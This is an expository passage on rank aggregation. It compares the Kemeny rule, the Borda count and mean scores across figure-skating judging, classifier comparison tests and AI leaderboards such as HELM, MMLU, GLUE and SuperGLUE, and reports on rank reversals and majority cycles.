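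Some medal places also differ between the Kemeny rule and the older official rule. In one competition the Kemeny rule gives third place to a skater whom the older rule put fourth. It also ties skaters whom the older rule had separated, twice for first place, once for second and four times for third. Truchon compares these differences with a study by Jonathan Levin and Barry Nalebuff of 30 British union elections. Many voting systems would have produced the same top choices in those elections and differed only lower down, as methods tend to do when voters agree.

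None of these comparisons shows which order was right, because nobody knows the true order of the skaters. Gilbert Bassett and Joseph Persky avoided this problem by simulating judges whose marks were true values plus random errors. In the simulations, the older official rule picked the true winner 54 percent of the time, and adding up the marks did so 46 percent of the time. Bassett and Persky did not test the Borda count or the Kemeny rule.

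### Comparing learning algorithms by average rank

Researchers who invent a machine learning algorithm usually test it against others on many data sets. Ordering the algorithms by their average place across the data sets gives a Borda order. In 2006, Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* recommended using the Friedman test to check whether the average places differ by more than chance would explain, and follow-up tests to compare particular algorithms.

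The usual follow-up test compares two algorithms by the gap between their average places. With m algorithms and n data sets, the gap counts as significant if it exceeds z√(m(m + 1)/(6n)), where z is a cutoff that rises with the number of pairs tested. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) object in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the result for two algorithms depends on which others are in the table.

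In their first example, algorithms A and B each score 80 on ten data sets where the other scores 50. Any test that compares only these two finds no difference. Three more algorithms are then added. On the ten data sets where B wins, all three fall between B and A, so B finishes four places ahead. On the other ten, none of them falls between the two, so A finishes one place ahead. B's average place is therefore 1.5 better than A's. Significance requires a gap of about 1.4, so B is significantly better according to the test.

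The average-rank test can also miss a real difference. Suppose B is better than A by one and a half standard deviations, and the table also contains three algorithms that are much stronger than both. These three nearly always take the first three places, so the gap between the average ranks of A and B is the same as it would be without them. But the gap required for significance grows by a factor of √5 because there are five algorithms instead of two. With 20 data sets, a test that only counts the wins of A and B against each other detects the difference 94 percent of the time, while the average-rank test detects it 4.6 percent of the time.

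Benavoli and colleagues then looked for the problem in real results from seven algorithms on 54 data sets. They compared naive Bayes, a simple classification method, with an improved version called hidden naive Bayes. In one table of four algorithms, the improved version was 0.76 places ahead, more than the 0.66 needed for significance. When one of the other two algorithms was replaced, the gap fell to 0.61 and was no longer significant. The test found a significant difference between the two versions in 7 of the 10 possible tables of four algorithms, 9 of the 10 tables of five and 3 of the 5 tables of six.

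Changing the other methods in the comparison changed the test's result in these two tables, but hidden naive Bayes stayed ahead of plain naive Bayes. In the second table, which compared four methods, hidden naive Bayes had the best average rank and plain naive Bayes the worst, yet the test could not distinguish them.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared. The sign test counts how many data sets each one wins, which is the pairwise tally that the Kemeny rule starts from. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of the differences. For the naive Bayes pair, it gives a probability of 0.0002 that chance alone would produce so large a difference, whichever other algorithms are in the table. Because these tests compare one pair at a time, they don't produce an overall ranking, and their results for different pairs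 can still form a cycle.

### What leaderboards use

Leaderboards for AI models have moved in both directions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat MTEB, a collection of tests for models that turn text into numerical vectors, as averaging scores. Two years later, Gordienko and colleagues name it as an example of the growing use of the Borda score. Zhang and Hardt also list HELM, its counterpart HEIM for image generators, and BigCode for programming as leaderboards that ranked models by win rate.

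In 2025, HELM's organisers at Stanford chose the mean score for HELM Capabilities, partly so that a model's result would no longer depend on the other models in the table. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), which tests models on Arabic, also ranks by mean score. The choice of method may have made little difference to first place there, since the model with the highest mean also came first on at least six of the tests.

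### When another model joins the table

Adding a model to a ranking by average place can change the order of the models already in it. Gordienko and colleagues tested this with HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, speed and brevity, then added one more model and ranked them again. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair of the original 15 changed order.

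In world history, adding Llama-2, which finished last of the 16 models, moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all the others, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude-3-Opus down one place on speed and left GPT-3.5 where it was. The two versions of GPT-4 stayed in first and second place.

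The figure of 44 makes the reversals seem more serious than they are, because a subject counts if even one of the 105 pairs among the fifteen models reverses. A newcomer that is less accurate than all the others can also lower a model by at most two places in total, one on speed and one on brevity, so it can reverse only pairs that were already nearly tied. Such near-ties are common with three lists.

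In *Vote'n'Rank* (2023), Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues measured the same effect with tests as the voters. They started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the rest one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of the existing ones. They used two collections of language tests, GLUE with 30 systems and SuperGLUE with 22. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Method | GLUE, 28 additions | SuperGLUE, 20 additions |
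|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| First places only | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Number of majorities won | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |

More than a quarter of the newly added systems changed the Borda order of the existing ones. Counting majorities was about three times as stable on GLUE and six times as stable on SuperGLUE. Part of the advantage of such methods may come from ties, whereas the Borda count separated almost all the systems.

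Unlike those two studies, Zhang and Hardt measured how far the top of a table can move, using eleven leaderboards based on win rates. They ranked the best fifth of the models on their own, then searched the rest for the set whose addition would change this order most. In more than half of the leaderboards, some model moved by at least half the length of the table. In one set of HEIM's tests, 40 percent of the pairs of models changed order.

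Here the failure does reach the top places, but the number of places involved depends on the size of the leaderboard. HEIM had 26 models, so its top fifth is about five models, and half that length is two places. HELM had 67 models, so its top fifth is about 13 models, and half that length is six places. These are also worst cases, found by a search that chose the most damaging combination of newcomers. Real entrants don't arrive in that combination unless somebody arranges it.

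### The price of varied tests

Zhang and Hardt mainly wanted to know why some leaderboards are more fragile than others, and they attribute this to disagreement between the tests. They measured this disagreement, or diversity, on a scale from 0, when every test ranks the models in the same order, to 1, when the orders have nothing in common. For the eleven leaderboards based on win rates, diversity had a 0.61 correlation with the share of top pairs that newcomers could reverse.

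If every test places A above B, A has a higher win rate than B, and adding a newcomer can't change that. A newcomer can reverse their order only if the tests disagree about them, because it has to land between the two on tests where the one with the lower win rate ranks higher. Stability alone therefore doesn't make a leaderboard useful, since one built from ten copies of the same test would be perfectly stable.

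Zhang and Hardt used a different experiment for the seven leaderboards based on mean scores, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' means. They calculated what would happen if the organisers replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks all the gaps between models on that test by the same proportion, so the models stay in the same order on the test, but the test has less influence on the average. In this experiment, the correlation between diversity and the share of reversible pairs was 0.96.

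OpenLLM, a leaderboard that combined tests of reasoning, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and this kind of noise could reverse the order of 54 percent of its pairs of models. GLUE, whose tests are much alike, had a diversity of 0.16, and the noise could reverse 11 percent of its pairs. Ranking by mean score therefore keeps existing models in the same order when new ones are added, but the order can still change if a test spreads the models out more or less than before.

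The noise was extreme and could replace about 99 percent of a test's answers. Even noise that left at least half of the answers correct could reverse 13 percent of the pairs on OpenLLM. The trend lines include two artificial leaderboards, one with identical tests and one with random scores, which make the trade-off look tidier than it does on the real leaderboards alone.

Zhang and Hardt did not test the Kemeny rule. Adding candidates should affect it less, because a new candidate can change the order of the others only where there is a majority cycle. There is now better evidence on how often these cycles occur.

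### How often majorities cycle

Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles in 57 MMLU subjects and found them in 51. They also ran a test without a search, using 83 sets of three to nine models and all 42 ways of choosing three to six measures, which gave 198,702 profiles over the 57 subjects. The majorities gave a coherent order in 93.7 percent of these profiles, compared with 66.6 percent for random lists of the same sizes.

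The averaged values differ widely. Four of the six measures were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match an answer to the key. The other two were running time and output length. The results with three measures were as follows.

| Measures | Single-peaked | Coherent majority order |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.4% | 99.9% |
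| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.8% | 80.8% |

Cycles also become more common as the number of models grows. With three measures as voters, the share of coherent orders fell from 98 percent for three models to 80 percent for nine. With four measures and nine models, it was 58 percent, though an even number of voters also allows ties.

Gordienko and colleagues test three conditions that rule out cycles when the number of lists is odd. All three work by excluding a combination of lists that every cycle requires. If a majority places A over B and a majority places B over C, the two majorities share at least one list, which ranks the three options ABC. If a majority also places C over A, completing the cycle, then by the same argument some list ranks them BCA and another ranks them CAB. In these three lists, each option comes first, second and last once.

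- Single-peaked lists, like those of the voters choosing a temperature: of any three options, the one in the middle of the line is never last, so the three lists can't all occur.
- Group-separable lists: any set of options splits into two groups, and each list places one group entirely above the other. Of any three options, the one that is alone in its group is never second.
- Nearly identical lists: no two lists differ on more than one pair. ABC and BCA differ on two.

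One example shows that a single-peaked profile can still contain real disagreement. On questions about human ageing, the later of two versions of GPT-4 was the most accurate (85.7 percent), GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest output. The earlier GPT-4 was second on accuracy and speed, so it beats each rival by 2 to 1. The Borda count gives the same order as these pairwise majorities.

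However, the conditions mostly hold where there is little to decide. The lists were single-peaked in every subject for 411 of the 415 sets made up only of accuracy measures, but for only 1,015 of the 3,071 sets that included running time or length. The conditions therefore can't be assumed for a leaderboard that weighs quality against running time or length.

A coherent order often exists without any of these conditions, and choosing a winner requires even less. Gordienko and colleagues also checked two collections of results from ordinary learning algorithms. PMLB covers six algorithms measured on accuracy and robustness, and OpenML covers seven measured on accuracy and two running times.

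| Results | Profiles | Coherent majority order | One option beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: accuracy, time, length | 4,731 | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 50% | 76% |

No option beat all the others by majority in 16 percent of the MMLU profiles and nearly a quarter of the OpenML data sets. Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist in such cases, made up of the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. This shortlist was smaller than the full field for 18 of the 19 OpenML data sets without a winner. The user then chooses from it based on what they care about most.

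A majority winner can still win by chance. When Gordienko and colleagues redrew the MMLU questions at random and recalculated all three measures, the original winner still beat every other model in 87 percent of the draws, and the whole order stayed the same in 76 percent. Altering running times by up to 10 percent could change the winner in about one case in seven.

### Whether the winner changed

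Much of the older evidence comes from language tests used before today's chatbots. In 2022, Colombo and colleagues proposed ranking systems by the Kemeny rule, but they computed the Borda count as a faster substitute. They compared the Borda count with the mean score on the leaderboards for GLUE (105 systems), SuperGLUE (24 systems) and XTREME, a multilingual collection (15 systems).

On the finished GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME leaderboards, ranking by mean score and by Borda count put the same system first but ordered some lower places differently. The top three systems were the same under both methods on GLUE and SuperGLUE. On XTREME, the system with the third-best mean came sixth in the Borda order.

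When they instead ranked systems from scores on individual texts, the average, the one-stage ranking and the two-stage ranking nearly always chose different winners and never agreed on the top three. The one-stage and two-stage Borda orders had rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.28, where 0 means no relation. Both methods count the same data, so the most likely explanation for such weak agreement is that these texts barely separated the systems and each method's order was mostly noise.

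Rofin and colleagues compared eight voting rules with the mean score. On GLUE, only two of the eight chose a different winner from the mean. The system with the highest mean beat each of the 29 others by majority, so the Kemeny rule would also have put it first.

On SuperGLUE, all of the eight rules except the Borda count gave a different result from the mean. These must include the rule that accepts only a Condorcet winner, which chose nobody because no system beat all the others. Three rules, including the count of first places and the count of majorities, ranked the human baseline first. A fourth tied it with the machine that had the highest average. Many researchers at the time took the leaderboards as proof that machines had overtaken people on these tests, but on SuperGLUE that conclusion depended on averaging the scores.

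Rofin and colleagues left out the Kemeny rule because finding its winner is NP-hard. That is a weak reason for a leaderboard of this size, since the integer program for 30 systems has only 8,120 three-cycle constraints.

The winner changed most in their last experiment. They trained seven small language models on the GLUE tasks and ranked the models by performance, efficiency and fairness. They measured efficiency on each task by power, running time, GPU time and carbon emissions. The weighted versions gave performance 40 percent of the weight, and efficiency and fairness 30 percent each.

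| Method | Winner | Place of DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Mean performance | DeBERTa | 1st |
| Borda count over all measures | DistilRoBERTa | 7th |
| Borda count with weighted groups | DistilBERT | 5th |
| Borda count within groups, then weighted | ALBERT | 4th |

DeBERTa performed best but used the most computing power. The four measures of efficiency largely repeat each other, so the plain Borda count penalized it for this four times on every task, and it fell from first place to last. Weighting the groups removed the repetition, but the winner still depended on the ranking procedure. The last two rows use the same weights, yet the winner changed from DistilBERT to ALBERT when the researchers ranked in two stages.
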